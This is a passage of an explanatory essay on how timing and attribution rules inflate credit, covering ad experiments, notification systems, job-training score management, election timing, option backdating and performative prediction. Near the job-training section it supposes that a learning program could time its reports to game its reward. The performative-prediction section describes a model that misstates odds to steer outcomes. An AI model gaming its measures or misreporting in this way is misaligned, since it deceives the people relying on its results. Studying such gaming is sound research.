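An advertiser can withhold an ad from some people at random and count how many of them buy anyway. This can be done quickly, while a similar comparison might take an investor decades. In one large set of these experiments on Meta's platforms, the standard count of results credited to ads was higher than the number the ads caused, by about 20% for e-commerce companies and 100% for travel companies. When eBay stopped paying for ads on searches for its own name, it lost almost no visitors.

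### How last-click attribution favours ready buyers

Last-click attribution credits a purchase to the most recent ad if the customer clicked it within a set period, often seven days. It is stricter than the last-touch rule, which also counts ads the customer saw but didn't click, but a click is weak evidence that the ad changed the customer's decision.

Suppose a shoe shop shows an ad to 1,000 people who have left shoes in their online baskets. Without the ad, 300 of them would buy, and the ad persuades 10 more. Of these 310 buyers, 100 click the ad to get back to the shop, so it gets credit for 100 sales but causes only 10. The shop also shows the ad to 1,000 people who have never visited its website. Five of them would buy anyway, and the ad persuades 20 more. Only 15 of these 25 buyers click the ad, so it gets credit for 15 sales but causes 20.

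A program that learns from the credited sales will find that a full basket strongly predicts a sale. It will bid more for people with full baskets and less for strangers, which moves money to the group on whom the ad has half as much effect.

Meta's system also targets likely buyers. Wernerfelt, Tuchman and colleagues (2024) explain in *Estimating the Value of Offsite Tracking Data to Advertisers* that advertisers' websites and apps send purchase data to Meta, which uses it to predict who will buy. Its system then tries to spend each advertiser's budget on people with a high predicted chance of buying, which includes their chance of buying without seeing the ad.

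These ads can still bring in extra customers. Wernerfelt and colleagues withheld ads at random from some users in the campaigns of more than 70,000 advertisers, and also ran a version of each campaign aimed at people likely to click instead of people likely to buy. The median cost of each extra customer was $38.16 with the purchase forecast and $49.93 with the click forecast. Like the rough forecast in the 1,000-day example, a purchase forecast can help by steering ads away from people with almost no interest in the product.

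However, the experiment compared likely buyers only with likely clickers. It did not test a program that looked for people the ad would persuade, the approach that did better in the Yahoo campaigns described earlier. Two of the four researchers worked for Meta at the time.

### Two early experiments

People who see an online ad are already online, so they also tend to do more of everything else there. Randall Lewis, Justin Rao and David Reiley called this problem "activity bias" in *Here, There, and Everywhere* (2011). In one of their experiments, Yahoo showed a company's ad on its front page but withheld it from a random control group. People who saw the ad made 5.4% more searches related to the brand than the control group did. The researchers then estimated the effect without the control group, as an analyst with no experiment would have to, by comparing people who had seen the ad with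 people who had not. Those estimates ranged from about 870% to 1,200%, depending on the adjustments used.

Another of their experiments measured sign-ups at a competitor of the advertiser. People were much more likely to join the competitor on the day they saw the ad than on other days, although the experiment showed that the ad had very little effect on those sign-ups. An ad system can therefore look effective without a sophisticated forecast, just by showing ads only when people are online, when sign-ups are already more likely.

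Search ads have a stronger version of the problem, because a search often reveals what the person is about to do. *Consumer Heterogeneity and Paid Search Effectiveness* (Thomas Blake, Chris Nosko and Steven Tadelis, 2015) reports a test of this at eBay. In March 2012, eBay stopped buying ads on Yahoo and Microsoft's search engines for searches that included the word "eBay", but kept buying them on Google for comparison. Unpaid search results replaced 99.5% of the lost clicks. Most of these people had been using the ad as a link to a site they were already looking for.

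A second test covered searches that did not mention eBay. eBay switched off its Google ads for about two months in roughly 30% of US media markets, chosen at random. Sales there fell by less than 1%, too little to distinguish from chance. The researchers estimated that eBay lost 63 cents of every dollar it spent on these ads, with a wide margin of error. A simple analysis of past spending and sales had suggested a return of more than 4,000%, and controlling for time and place only reduced this to about 1,600%. The ads brought in new and infrequent customers, but most of the money went on regular customers who would have bought anyway.

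The eBay study received a lot of press coverage, but few companies followed eBay's example. In *Firms' Reactions to Public Information on Business Practices*, Rao and Simonov (2018) examined five years of bidding data and estimate that 11% of the companies in eBay's position, with no competitors advertising on their names, stopped buying those ads. They found no sign that companies began to experiment more. A company whose rivals do buy ads on its name has a better reason to keep paying, since a rival's ad could take the top spot if it stopped.

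### What the Meta experiments found

The best recent measure comes from *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2026), which analysed 998 experiments that US advertisers ran on Facebook, Instagram and Meta's wider ad network between November 2019 and March 2020. In the median experiment, 10% of the audience formed a control group that could not see the ads. Most experiments tracked several kinds of conversion, such as page views, additions to a basket and purchases, so the data contain 2,226 results.

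For each result, the researchers calculated the effect per dollar:

Effect per dollar = people in test group × (conversion rate in test group − conversion rate in control group) / cost

Suppose a campaign costs $50,000 and has a million people in its test group. If 0.6% of them buy, compared with 0.5% of the control group, the ads caused 1,000 purchases, or 0.02 per dollar. If 1,500 people clicked an ad and bought within seven days, last-click attribution would give 0.03 per dollar.

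Across all the experiments, the average last-click figure was 1.33 times the average effect. The ratio was 1.2 in e-commerce, 1.5 in retail and 2.0 in travel. Gordon and colleagues conclude that about half of the last-click conversions in travel would have happened without the ads.

The true share of credited conversions that would have happened anyway could be higher, because last-click attribution also misses people who see an ad, don't click and buy later. Suppose ads get credit for 200 conversions and cause 100, but 20 of those 100 came from people who never clicked. Then the ads caused only 80 of the 200 credited conversions, and the other 60% would have happened anyway. Comparing the totals gives only 50%, because the 20 missed conversions offset part of the overcount.

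The researchers also asked how well the last-click figure predicts the effect of a particular campaign. They used

R² = 1 − (squared errors of the prediction) / (squared errors from always guessing the average)

with more weight on expensive campaigns. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a prediction no better than the average scores 0. Last-click attribution scored 0.19, which means it explained 19% of the variation in effect per dollar. In retail and travel its score was below zero, so an advertiser would have done better by assuming that every campaign had an average effect. In e-commerce it scored 0.90.

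Last-click attribution is more informative than the 19% suggests. The rank correlation between the last-click figures and the true effects was 0.89, so campaigns with more credited conversions per dollar usually had larger effects. Last-click figures might therefore be good enough for choosing between two campaigns, but they could easily mislead an advertiser deciding whether a campaign paid for itself, because that depends on the size of the effect.

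### Predicting effects without an experiment

Running an experiment for every campaign is expensive, partly because the control group sees no ads. Gordon and colleagues therefore trained a model to predict the effect from information that Meta has about any campaign. Some of this information is available before the campaign, such as the industry, the audience and the bidding method. The rest is available after it has run, including the number of conversions, the share of people who saw an ad, and last-click counts over periods from an hour to 28 days.

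The model is a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. From the experiments, which provide both last-click counts and true effects, it learns how far to discount the counts for different kinds of campaign. If the counts for travel campaigns are usually twice the true effect, for example, it can learn to halve them. It then applies the same correction to campaigns that had no control group.

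| Information given to the model | Variation explained |
|---|---|
| Campaign settings and advertiser details | 35% |
| Plus total conversions | 46% |
| Plus seven-day last-click conversions | 85% |
| Plus the remaining measures | 88% |

Last-click counts are therefore the most useful addition to the model, even though they are a poor measure of an ad's effect by themselves. Gordon and colleagues suggest that this may be true only of social media, where people are usually browsing when they see an ad, so someone who stops to click and then buys may well have been influenced by it. They warn against assuming that the method would work as well on search engines, where a person who clicks may already have decided to buy.

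The 88% is for campaigns much like those in the training data. One experiment could supply several results, so the model may have predicted a campaign's purchases after training on its page views. With advertisers it had never seen, it explained 72%. The researchers also trained it without any campaigns of a given kind and then tested it on that kind:

| Campaigns to predict | Trained on the same kind | Trained only on other kinds |
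|---|---|---|
| Aimed mainly at new customers | 81% | 80% |
| Run in 2020, with training data from 2019 | 81% | 60% |
| Travel | 81% | 56% |
| Small advertisers | 86% | 30% |

The figures for small advertisers come from only 55 results. The drop between 2019 and 2020 is more worrying, because the campaigns were at most a few months apart. All the data predate Apple's 2021 change that made it easier for iPhone users to refuse tracking, so Meta would need newer experiments to use such a model today. It would need many, since the model explained only 37% of the variation when trained on 50 results and 72% when trained on 400.

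The benefit for an advertiser is also smaller than the gap between 19% and 88% suggests. Gordon and colleagues supposed that a manager calls a campaign successful if its effect per dollar passes a threshold. With a typical threshold for purchases and similar outcomes, last-click figures led to a different verdict from the experiment in about 19% of cases, and the model in about 12%. Most of the last-click errors made failed campaigns look successful.

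Moakler works for Meta. Gordon and Zettelmeyer used to work there part-time and now hold positions at both Amazon and their universities. Amazon's advertising business uses a version of the model. These ties gave the researchers data that outsiders cannot get, so nobody independent has checked the results on the same data.

In 2025, Meta launched a product called Incremental Attribution, which estimates which conversions happened because of an ad. Advertisers can set the delivery system to optimize for those conversions instead of all credited ones. Gordon and colleagues say that Meta developed it separately, using similar methods and a large set of past experiments, but they give no figures for its accuracy. Because Meta sells the ads, an advertiser would still want to check the estimates with an occasional experiment.

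### When should an app send a notification?

For some notifications, the only remaining decision is when to send them. LinkedIn tells users about colleagues' birthdays and work anniversaries, and it can do so at any time over several hours or days. It could send a notification just before the user was going to open the app anyway, or when it would prompt a visit that wouldn't otherwise have happened. If LinkedIn credited the notification with any visit that followed, sending it just before an expected visit could look like the better choice.

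One common approach is to predict whether the user will open the message. *Should I send this notification?* (O'Brien, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes a Twitter system that sent a message if the predicted chance of an open passed a threshold. The researchers replaced it with a reinforcement learning system that tried to maximize the number of messages each user would open over time. The new system could hold back a dull message so that the user wouldn't learn to ignore the next one. But it still gave an unsent message a score of zero, even if the user would have visited Twitter without it. It could therefore get credit for messaging someone at 7:59 who checks Twitter at eight every morning.

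O'Brien and colleagues had seen in past data that people who ignored several messages in a row were less likely to open the next, but did not know how much of this pattern the messages had caused. They tested several versions of the new system, each assuming a different share, on randomly assigned users for 33 days. The results below are relative to the old threshold rule.

| Policy | Messages sent | Open rate | Daily active users |
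|---|---|---|---|
| Send every message, up to the usual daily limit | +16.8% | −12.0% | +0.41% |
| New system, assuming 20% of the pattern is causal, with a higher daily limit | −5.8% | +8.0% | +0.20% |
| New system, assuming 40%, with the usual limit | −13.1% | +14.5% | −0.34% |

Open rate and daily active users rank the three policies in opposite orders. Daily active users include people who came without a message, so with random assignment, this measure shows what each policy changed. A manager who judged the policies by open rate would have picked the one that lost users. Sending everything may still not be the best policy, because too many ignored messages may lead people to turn notifications off, and the experiment was too short to measure this precisely.

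LinkedIn instead estimated how much a notification would change the chance of a visit. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *A State Transition Model for Mobile Notifications via Survival Analysis*, consider a user who last visited or received a notification W hours ago. Let F₀(t) be the chance that someone in this user's current situation returns within t hours of that event. The chance of a visit in the next T hours without a new notification is then

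P(visit | not send) = [F₀(W + T) − F₀(W)] / [1 − F₀(W)]

The top of the fraction is the chance of returning during those T hours. Dividing by the bottom takes into account that the user has already stayed away for W hours. A new notification changes the number on the app's icon and starts a new waiting period, with its own curve F₁:

P(visit | send) = F₁(T)

The predicted effect is the difference:

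ΔF = P(visit | send) − P(visit | not send)

To estimate the curves, Yuan and colleagues assume that they have the form F(t) = 1 − exp(−λt^α), known as a Weibull distribution. A larger λ means a quicker return. In LinkedIn's data α was between 0 and 1, which means that the longer someone has been away, the less likely they are to return in the next hour. Suppose α = 0.5, λ = 0.2 without a new notification and 0.25 with one, and LinkedIn looks four hours ahead:

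| Hours since last visit or notification | Chance of visit if sent | Chance if not sent | Predicted effect (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 33% | 6 |
| 5 | 39% | 14% | 25 |
| 21 | 39% | 8% | 31 |

The chance of a visit after sending a notification is the same in every row, so a rule based on that chance alone would treat all the rows alike. LinkedIn's rule favours waiting, because the user becomes less likely to return unprompted over time.

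In practice, LinkedIn sent a notification if

ΔF / P(visit | not send) > κ

where κ is a threshold that the company tuned by experiment. Dividing by the baseline evens out the treatment of frequent and occasional visitors, but it can also favour tiny effects. Raising the chance of a visit from 1% to 2% gives a ratio of 1, whereas raising it from 40% to 60% gives only 0.5, although the second notification adds twenty times as much to the expected number of visits.

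The predicted effect may also be wrong. Yuan and colleagues trained the model on ordinary records, in which LinkedIn had not randomized when it sent notifications. If LinkedIn had tended to send them in the morning, when people open the app anyway, the model could count those visits as an effect of the notifications. Given one case in which the user visited within a day and one in which the user did not, the model ranked the visit higher about 85% of the time, compared with 73% for a standard model. But predictions of visits can be this accurate even when the estimated effect of notifications is wrong.

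A week-long randomized test provides better evidence. Users whose notifications followed the new rule made 1.86% more visits than users who received theirs immediately, and 0.67% more than users under a simple rule that held notifications back when several were already waiting. Because the test counted all visits, LinkedIn could not have produced these gains just by sending notifications to people who were about to visit anyway. The test shows that the rule as a whole worked better than the alternatives, but not that the predicted effect was right for each notification.

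LinkedIn later moved to reinforcement learning. *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Mobile Notifications* (Yuan, Muralidharan and colleagues, 2022) describes a system that earns a reward for any visit before its next decision, whether or not it has just sent a notification. It therefore gains nothing by sending one just before a visit that was coming anyway. The researchers also collected training data by deliberately varying the live system's decisions, which helps to separate the effect of sending a notification from patterns in when the earlier rule sent them.

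### Deliberate claims on other people's sales

The systems described so far can take undeserved credit without anyone intending it, but some people take it deliberately. App developers often pay advertising networks for each installation that follows a click on an ad. In a fraud called click injection, an app already on someone's Android phone detects another app being installed and reports a fake ad click before the new app is first opened. The fraudster can predict the installation almost perfectly because it has already begun, and receives the fee under last-click attribution.

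Click injection is a well-timed report of a click that the person never made. Investigators can sometimes catch it from the timestamps, because a click that comes after a download has started cannot have caused the download.

In a 2017 complaint against its advertising agency, Fetch Media, Uber alleged that it had paid for many installations that ads had not caused. According to the complaint, total installations did not fall materially when Uber suspended the campaign, but fewer were credited to ads and more were recorded as unpaid. Fetch denied the allegations.

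A dispute over Honey, a browser extension owned by PayPal, concerns the same attribution rule. Honey looks for discount codes when a shopper reaches the checkout. Many online shops pay a commission to whoever referred the customer, such as a video reviewer, and usually identify that person by the last referral link the customer used. In a lawsuit in federal court in California, online creators allege that Honey replaced their referral codes with its own at the checkout and took commissions they had earned. Claims in the case survived a motion to dismiss in June 2026, which means the court found that the alleged facts, if true, could support a legal claim. The court did not decide whether PayPal is liable.

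PayPal has said that Honey follows industry rules, including last-click attribution, and that it helps shops by reducing abandoned baskets. Both claims could be true without showing how much Honey or the creators contributed to a sale. A discount code may save a sale the shop would have lost, but a shopper at the checkout is already likely to buy. The creators' commissions may also include sales to people who had decided to buy before they watched the video. Measuring Honey's contribution would require comparing shoppers who were offered its help with similar shoppers who were not.

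Critics also allege that Honey's software behaved differently for users it flagged as likely auditors. If so, an auditor could have seen the extension keep a creator's referral code that it would have replaced for an ordinary shopper.

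## What do people do when they are judged by results and choose the timing?

Some of the best evidence on how people time their results comes from a US government programme that trained disadvantaged people for work. The Job Training Partnership Act of 1982 funded more than 620 local training centres. The Department of Labor judged them largely by how many trainees had jobs on the day they left, and staff could choose that day.

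### Choosing the day a trainee leaves

The programme was supposed to raise people's earnings, but measuring its effect would have required estimating what they would have earned without training. A randomized experiment at 16 of the centres took seven years and, by one estimate, cost over $21 million. The department therefore used quicker measures (Courty and Marschke 2003, *Making Government Accountable*). The most important was the share of each year's leavers who had a job on their official leaving date. Centres that beat their target received extra money, which averaged 7% of a centre's budget in 1987 (Courty and Marschke 2011, *The JTPA Incentive System*).

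Under an earlier programme, centres had kept some people's cases open for two or three years after the last contact, apparently to avoid reporting them as failures. The department now required centres to close a case once 90 days had passed without any training. Staff could still choose when to close a case within those 90 days, and Courty and Marschke found that they used this choice. On average, centres closed the cases of trainees with jobs as soon as training ended. For trainees without jobs, they waited until a job began or, if none did, until the last day allowed.

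Suppose 100 of 200 trainees have a job when training ends, and another 25 find one within 90 days. The centre reports an employment rate of 62.5%, although the rate at the end of training was 50%, a fifth lower. Courty and Marschke estimate that measuring employment on the last day of training would have lowered the centres' results by a similar amount, 20% on average.

The staff could wait for the outcome before choosing the date, so they didn't need a forecast. Heckman, Heinrich and Smith (2011), in *Lessons for Advancing Future Performance Standards Systems*, report that some centres went further, enrolling some people for job-search help or on-the-job training only after they had found a job.

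Centres had another choice at the end of the financial year. Suppose a centre has a target of 64%, has closed 100 cases, and still has ten open cases of unemployed people whose 90 days run into the next year.

| Trainees with jobs, out of 100 | Rate if the centre holds the ten cases back | Rate if it closes them now | Better choice for the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80% | 72.7% | Close them, since it meets the target anyway |
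| 65 | 65% | 59.1% | Hold them back |
| 50 | 50% | 45.5% | Close them, since it misses the target anyway |

Much as the table suggests, centres typically closed these cases sooner when they were far above or far below their target. This is the strongest evidence that they were managing their scores, because a trainee's need for help doesn't depend on how close the centre is to its target.

The department did try to allow for easy and hard conditions. It lowered a centre's target if local unemployment was high or if its trainees belonged to groups that usually found fewer jobs. In one worked example, this reduced the target from 62.4% to 56.6%. But the department calculated the targets from the past results of other centres, which had also trained people and could also choose their dates, so the targets did not estimate what would have happened without training. If every centre inflated its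 results, later targets would rise too, and a centre that stopped doing so could lose its bonus.

### Did the timing do any harm?

Choosing the date that makes results look best might change only the records. In a chapter of *The Performance of Performance Standards* (Heckman, Heinrich and colleagues, 2011), Courty and Marschke distinguish "accounting manipulation", which only raises a score, from "gaming", which also wastes resources or damages the organization's real goal. A funder who knows that every score is inflated by the same amount can subtract that amount, but this does not recover wasted staff time.

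Courty and Marschke (2002), in *An Empirical Investigation of Gaming Responses to Explicit Performance Incentives*, concluded that the centres' timing harmed the real goal. The centres that manipulated their dates most had the smallest earnings gains per trainee. Courty and Marschke think that watching for the best moment to close each case took staff away from training. That is plausible, but the evidence of harm is weaker than the evidence of timing, because nobody randomly assigned centres to manipulate their dates, and a badly run centre might both train people poorly and work harder on its score.

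Heckman, Heinrich and Smith report a more basic problem with the measure: short-term results like these were only weakly related to the programme's long-term effect on earnings, and the relation was often negative. But they think critics exaggerated the danger of centres picking the most employable applicants. Training raised earnings by similar amounts at most skill levels, so a centre that chose people who would have found work anyway got more credit without contributing much less. This is like the 1,000-day example if the effect were the same on A days and B days.

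From 1990, the department phased in measures of trainees' employment over the three months after they left. Courty and Marschke later asked staff at the 16 centres from the experiment how they had responded. Nine of the 11 administrators who answered this part of the survey said case managers had begun monitoring former trainees until the three months were over. Some centres paid for childcare, transport or clothes, and case managers pressed employers to keep trainees on until the third month. All the administrators said contact stopped after the three months. Some of this help may have been valuable, but the new measures predicted long-term gains no better than the old ones.

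These centres show that a modest bonus can change how people time and record their work, but they are a poor guide to how software would respond. The managers could work out the best dates from the rules, whereas a program that learns by trial and error would have to discover them from its rewards. It might do so easily if it had thousands of cases to close. It could also check every trainee's status daily with little computation, so it might time its reports more thoroughly than people did while wasting less staff time.

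### Does a measure get worse once it is rewarded?

Researchers rarely see gaming directly. In *A General Test for Distortions in Performance Measures* (Courty and Marschke, 2008), the researchers propose looking for its effect on the data instead. Let M be a centre's score and V its true contribution. If centres start raising M in ways that do not raise V, the two should become less closely related. The test is whether

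corr(M, V) after the reward begins < corr(M, V) before it

Suppose that before the reward begins, M equals V plus unrelated noise, and V and the noise each have a variance of 1 across centres. The correlation between M and V is 1/√2, or about 0.71. Once the reward begins, centres add different amounts of gaming to M, unrelated to V or the noise and with a variance of 2. The correlation falls to 1/√4, or 0.5.

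The test can miss gaming altogether. If every centre adds the same 12 points to its score, the correlation stays at 0.71, even though all the scores are wrong. The correlation could even rise if the best centres also game the most. If it falls, we still could not conclude that centres timed their actions opportunistically without other evidence, because a fall does not show what kind of gaming took place.

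The test also needs scores from a time when nobody was paid for them, and a measure of the true goal from both before and after the reward begins. Nothing else that affects the relationship between the scores and the goal can change in between. Sloof and van Praag (2014), in *Testing for Distortions in Performance Measures*, point out that this is hard to guarantee when an organization chooses its own measure. A company may adopt a measure because it has recently tracked the company's value unusually well. The correlation would then probably fall back towards its normal level even if nobody gamed the measure.

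Sloof and van Praag applied the test to companies that began paying executives for economic value added, which is profit after tax minus a charge for the capital used. They compared how much the correlation changed at these companies and at similar companies that had not adopted the measure. If it fell by 0.20 at the adopters and by 0.15 at the others, only the extra 0.05 would count as evidence of distortion. They also looked at the covariance, which is the correlation before dividing by how much each quantity varies. In their model, if overall incentives have not weakened, a fall in covariance means that people are gaming the measure and not just putting useful effort into the wrong tasks.

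They concluded that executives could game economic value added, although it might still be better than the alternatives. They call the earlier result for the job-training centres "weak support". The pattern of closing dates at those centres is much more convincing than the change in correlation.

### Calling an election in good times

Voters often reward a government when the economy is doing well, whether or not the government is responsible. In many parliamentary systems, the government can also choose when to hold the election. Kayser (2005) distinguishes two ways of using this power in *Who Surfs, Who Manipulates?* Surfing is opportunistic timing, in which the government calls an election when the economy is already good, without changing the economy itself. Manipulation means intervening in the economy to make it look good by election day.

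A government that calls an early election and loses gives up the rest of its term. Kayser treats the decision as an optimal-stopping problem, in which someone must choose when to take an irreversible step while conditions keep changing. As a simplified example, suppose a new term lasts five years and the government wants as many years in office as possible, counting only this term and the next. It has a 90% chance of winning in a good economy and a 30% chance in a poor one, and next year's economy is equally likely to be good or poor.

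If the economy is good and one year of the term remains, the government compares

- Call now: 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 years
- Wait: 1 + 0.6 × 5 = 4 years

so it calls the election. With two years left, it should wait. It would keep the coming year and still have a chance to call an election in a good economy a year later, which makes waiting worth 5.25 years on average. In the final year, calling early pays if

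length of new term × (chance of winning now − average chance later) > time given up

If the economy mattered less, so that the chances were 70% and 50%, the left side would be only half a year and the government would wait. It would also wait if the term were three years, because 3 × 0.3 is less than one.

Kayser's model covers both surfing and manipulation and predicts how each responds to circumstances:

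| What increases | Surfing | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|
| Economic performance outside the government's control | More | Less |
| Economic volatility | More | Less |
| Maximum length of a term | More | More |
| Value of holding office | Less | More |

The model also predicts less manipulation in countries where governments choose the election date than in countries where it is fixed. Something similar happened at the job-training centres once the measure covered the three months after a trainee left. Choosing the leaving date became less useful, and staff worked harder to keep former trainees employed until the three months ended.

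### How much does an early election gain?

In *The Electoral Benefits of Opportunistic Election Timing*, Schleiter and Tavits studied 318 elections in 27 European countries between 1945 and 2013. They classified 44 as opportunistic, meaning that the government had called the election early to benefit from its popularity, its performance or a weak opposition. The prime minister's party won an average of 39.0% of the vote in these elections and 31.3% in elections held on schedule. Part of this gap could be because larger parties call more early elections.

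To separate the effect of timing, Schleiter and Tavits used differences in how much power each constitution gives the prime minister to call an election. They argue that most of these rules are old and hard to change, so the rules should affect votes only by making early elections more likely. Without other adjustments, they estimated a gain of about 11 percentage points. Adjusting for the decade, the party's previous vote share and the economy reduced the estimate to about 5 points, and in Western Europe alone it was 2 to 2.25.

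The direction of the result is more certain than its size. Countries that give prime ministers this power may differ in other ways that help large parties, although the result held in checks for how divided the party system was. The gain also includes the benefit of surprising the opposition, so only part of it is credit for a good economy.

Voters could cancel this advantage by punishing governments that call early elections. The political scientist Alastair Smith has argued that voters can take an early election as a sign of trouble ahead, since a government that expected good times to last would have less reason to hurry. Schleiter and Tavits, in *Voter Reactions to Incumbent Opportunism*, tested voters' reactions in four survey experiments with about 7,700 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read about an unnamed country whose government either held an election on schedule or called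 it early because the economy was strong. They then rated, on a five-point scale, how likely they would be to vote for the government.

In each of the first three experiments, an early election lowered the average rating by 0.21 points. People also thought the government was less competent, expected the economy to do worse and considered the election less fair. The fourth experiment also varied the economy. Changing it from strong to mixed lowered the rating by 0.71 points, while calling the election early lowered it by 0.12. These voters noticed the timing and disliked it, but they still gave the government most of the credit for the economy. The reaction could be larger or smaller in a real campaign.

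### Stock options before good news

Company executives have been accused of timing their pay in a similar way. A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares later at a fixed price, usually the market price on the day of the award. If the price is $100 that day and good news then raises it to $110, the executive can make $10 a share from a rise that was coming anyway. If the award were made after the news, the fixed price would be $110 and the executive would gain nothing from that rise.

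In *Good Timing* (1997), the economist David Yermack examined 620 option awards to chief executives of large US companies between 1992 and 1994. Share prices tended to do unusually well after the awards, and the pattern of earnings announcements suggested that executives were receiving options shortly before good news. Yermack considered and rejected the explanation that executives were moving the announcements instead.

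In 2000, David Aboody and Ron Kasznik studied companies that awarded stock options on a fixed schedule, so executives could not easily choose the date. They found signs that executives delayed good news and brought bad news forward, which would lower the share price on the day of the award. In Kayser's terms, timing news this way is closer to manipulation than to surfing.

In 2005, Erik Lie noticed that some of the gains after unscheduled awards came from rises in the whole stock market. Executives may know when their own company will have good news, but they can hardly predict the market that well. Lie suggested that companies had chosen some of the dates afterwards, picking a day when the price had been low. This practice, called backdating, uses hindsight instead of a forecast, as a training centre does when it waits to see who finds a job.

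From August 2002, a change in the law required US companies to report most awards to executives within two business days, which left little time to choose a date in hindsight. Randall Heron and Lie found in 2007 that the price pattern became much weaker after the change, and that what remained was concentrated in the days before the report and in awards that companies reported late. Most of the apparent foresight in the years just before the change was therefore probably backdating. It is less clear how much of Yermack's earlier result backdating explains, because the pattern had grown stronger since the early 1990s.

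## What if the forecast itself changes the outcome?

Some forecasts change the events they describe. In the first section, a newsletter's prediction that a sound bank would fail caused the failure. In such cases, an agent that seems only to have predicted an outcome may have helped to produce it. Other forecasts have no such effect. A rainmaker's forecast does not influence the rain, and a chief executive who expects good news does not create it by accepting stock options.

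### Models that change their own data

Machine learning normally assumes that a model's predictions have no influence on the data. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, dropped that assumption. Their example is a bank that predicts a high risk of default, charges the applicant a higher interest rate, and so makes default more likely. If a company deploys a model with parameters θ (the numbers that training adjusts), the cases it then sees come from a distribution D(θ), which depends on the model. The model's average error on those cases is its performative risk:

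PR(θ) = E[loss(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ)

Since θ affects both the predictions and the data, a company can reduce this error by predicting better or by making the outcomes easier to predict.

Perdomo and colleagues illustrate this with a biased coin. In a simplified version, a model predicts heads with probability 0.5 + θ, but the true probability is 0.5 + μ + εθ, where ε is the strength of the prediction's influence. With μ and ε both 0.2, three ways of choosing θ give these results:

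| Model | θ | Predicted chance of heads | True chance | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitted to data from before any predictions | 0.20 | 70% | 74% | 0.194 |
| Retrained until it stops changing | 0.25 | 75% | 75% | 0.188 |
| Chosen for the lowest error | 0.33 | 83% | 77% | 0.183 |

The model with θ = 0.25 is performatively stable, meaning that retraining it on the data it produces gives the same model. The model with θ = 0.33 is performatively optimal. Its forecast is almost 7 points too high, but the exaggeration pushes the coin's odds further from 50% and makes the outcome easier to predict. A developer who cares only about average error would therefore choose a model that steers the outcome and misstates the odds.

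Retraining usually converges if the outcome responds weakly enough to the prediction. Here each round removes four-fifths of the remaining gap between θ and 0.25, so θ goes from 0.20 to 0.24 and then 0.248. If the outcome were always the opposite of what the model predicted, the prediction would switch back and forth forever as the model was retrained.

### Foresight and influence can leave the same record

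Kim and Perdomo (2022), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, narrowed the idea to predictions that change a person's outcome but not the characteristics on which the prediction was based. They call this outcome performativity and describe it with a function

p*(x, ŷ) = the chance of the outcome for a person with characteristics x who receives prediction ŷ

The effect of predicting "yes" instead of "no" is then p*(x, yes) − p*(x, no). If this is zero for everyone, the prediction does not affect the outcome.

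Suppose a restaurant guide covers 1,000 new restaurants in each of three cities. In each city it recommends the 500 that look promising and predicts that they will survive their first year and the others will close. The cities differ in how much diners follow the guide:

| City | Promising, recommended | Promising, not recommended | Weak, recommended | Weak, not recommended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
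| A: nobody reads the guide | 90% | 90% | 10% | 10% |
| B: some diners follow it | 90% | 50% | 50% | 10% |
| C: nearly everyone follows it | 90% | 10% | 90% | 10% |

In each city, 450 of the recommended restaurants survive and 450 of the others close, so the guide is right 90% of the time. Without the guide, 500 restaurants would survive in city A, 300 in B and 100 in C. The guide therefore saves none in A, 200 in B and 400 in C (assuming the recommended restaurants don't take customers from the others). In city C, recommendations made by coin flip would also have been right 90% of the time.

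The log shows the same 80-point difference between recommended and other restaurants in each city. By the formula from the second section, that difference is all selection in city A, half selection and half effect in B, and all effect in C.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022), in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions*, prove a general version of this. If a model always gives the same prediction to people with the same characteristics, its records cannot in general separate the influence of the prediction from that of the characteristics. They describe three situations in which the records can be enough:

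- The predictions include some randomness, so similar people receive different ones.
- The predictions fall into a few categories while outcomes vary smoothly with people's characteristics. A jump in outcomes at the line between two categories is then a sign of influence.
- The model is much more complicated than the true relation between characteristics and outcomes, so its predictions vary in ways that the characteristics alone would not explain.

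All three require an organization to record its predictions, and often the response to them. From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin used a system that estimated each student's chance of graduating on time. According to *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025), the state gave schools no guidelines on how to act on the scores and did not systematically collect data on what they did. So when a student graduated after a warning, the warning could have been a false alarm, or the school could have helped the student graduate.

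### How much could the agent change?

A guide that nobody reads cannot save a restaurant, however good its predictions are. Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of how much influence a company could have:

P = the largest value, over all the actions f open to the company, of the average of E[dist(z(u), z_f(u))] over all people u

Here z(u) is a person's current data, z_f(u) is what the data would be if the company took action f, and dist measures the difference between the two. If a video site could change how long its users watch a certain kind of video by at most 30 minutes a week on average, its performative power over that viewing time is 30 minutes a week. Increases and decreases both count, so adding an hour a week for half the users and removing an hour for the rest counts as a 60-minute change, even though average viewing time stays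 the same.

Power also limits what a company can gain by steering. Hardt and colleagues prove that

error of a model trained on past data ≤ lowest possible performative risk + 4LP

where L measures how sensitive the error is to changes in the data. If P is close to zero, a company can do little better than predict well. In their simple market models, power is greatest for a monopoly that can tailor decisions to each person, and competition between two firms can reduce it to zero. But if many small firms coordinate, their power adds up. Something similar may have happened with the trading agents that bought the same cryptocurrency within an hour.

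An investigator can get a lower bound on P by measuring the effect of any single action, such as swapping the top two items on a page. Low power is more conclusive than high power, because a company that cannot change outcomes deserves little credit or blame for them, while a company with high power may not have used it.

### When the world is changing too

A bank's model may raise some customers' risk of default in the same year that a recession raises everyone's. Lee and Zrnic (2026), in *Partially Performative Prediction*, represent this as a mixture. At time t, a company that deploys model θ sees data from

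D_t(θ) = (1 − α_t) D(θ) + α_t P_t

The distribution P_t can change over time but does not depend on the model, and α_t is its share of the data. If α_t is 0, the data depend entirely on the model, as in the original theory. If α_t is 1, the model has no influence on them.

Lee and Zrnic examine how well a company can keep up by retraining on its latest data. They measure regret, the total extra error compared with the model that would be stable at each moment. Under certain conditions on the loss and on the strength of the response,

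regret ≤ constant × (starting distance from the stable model + total distance the stable model moves)

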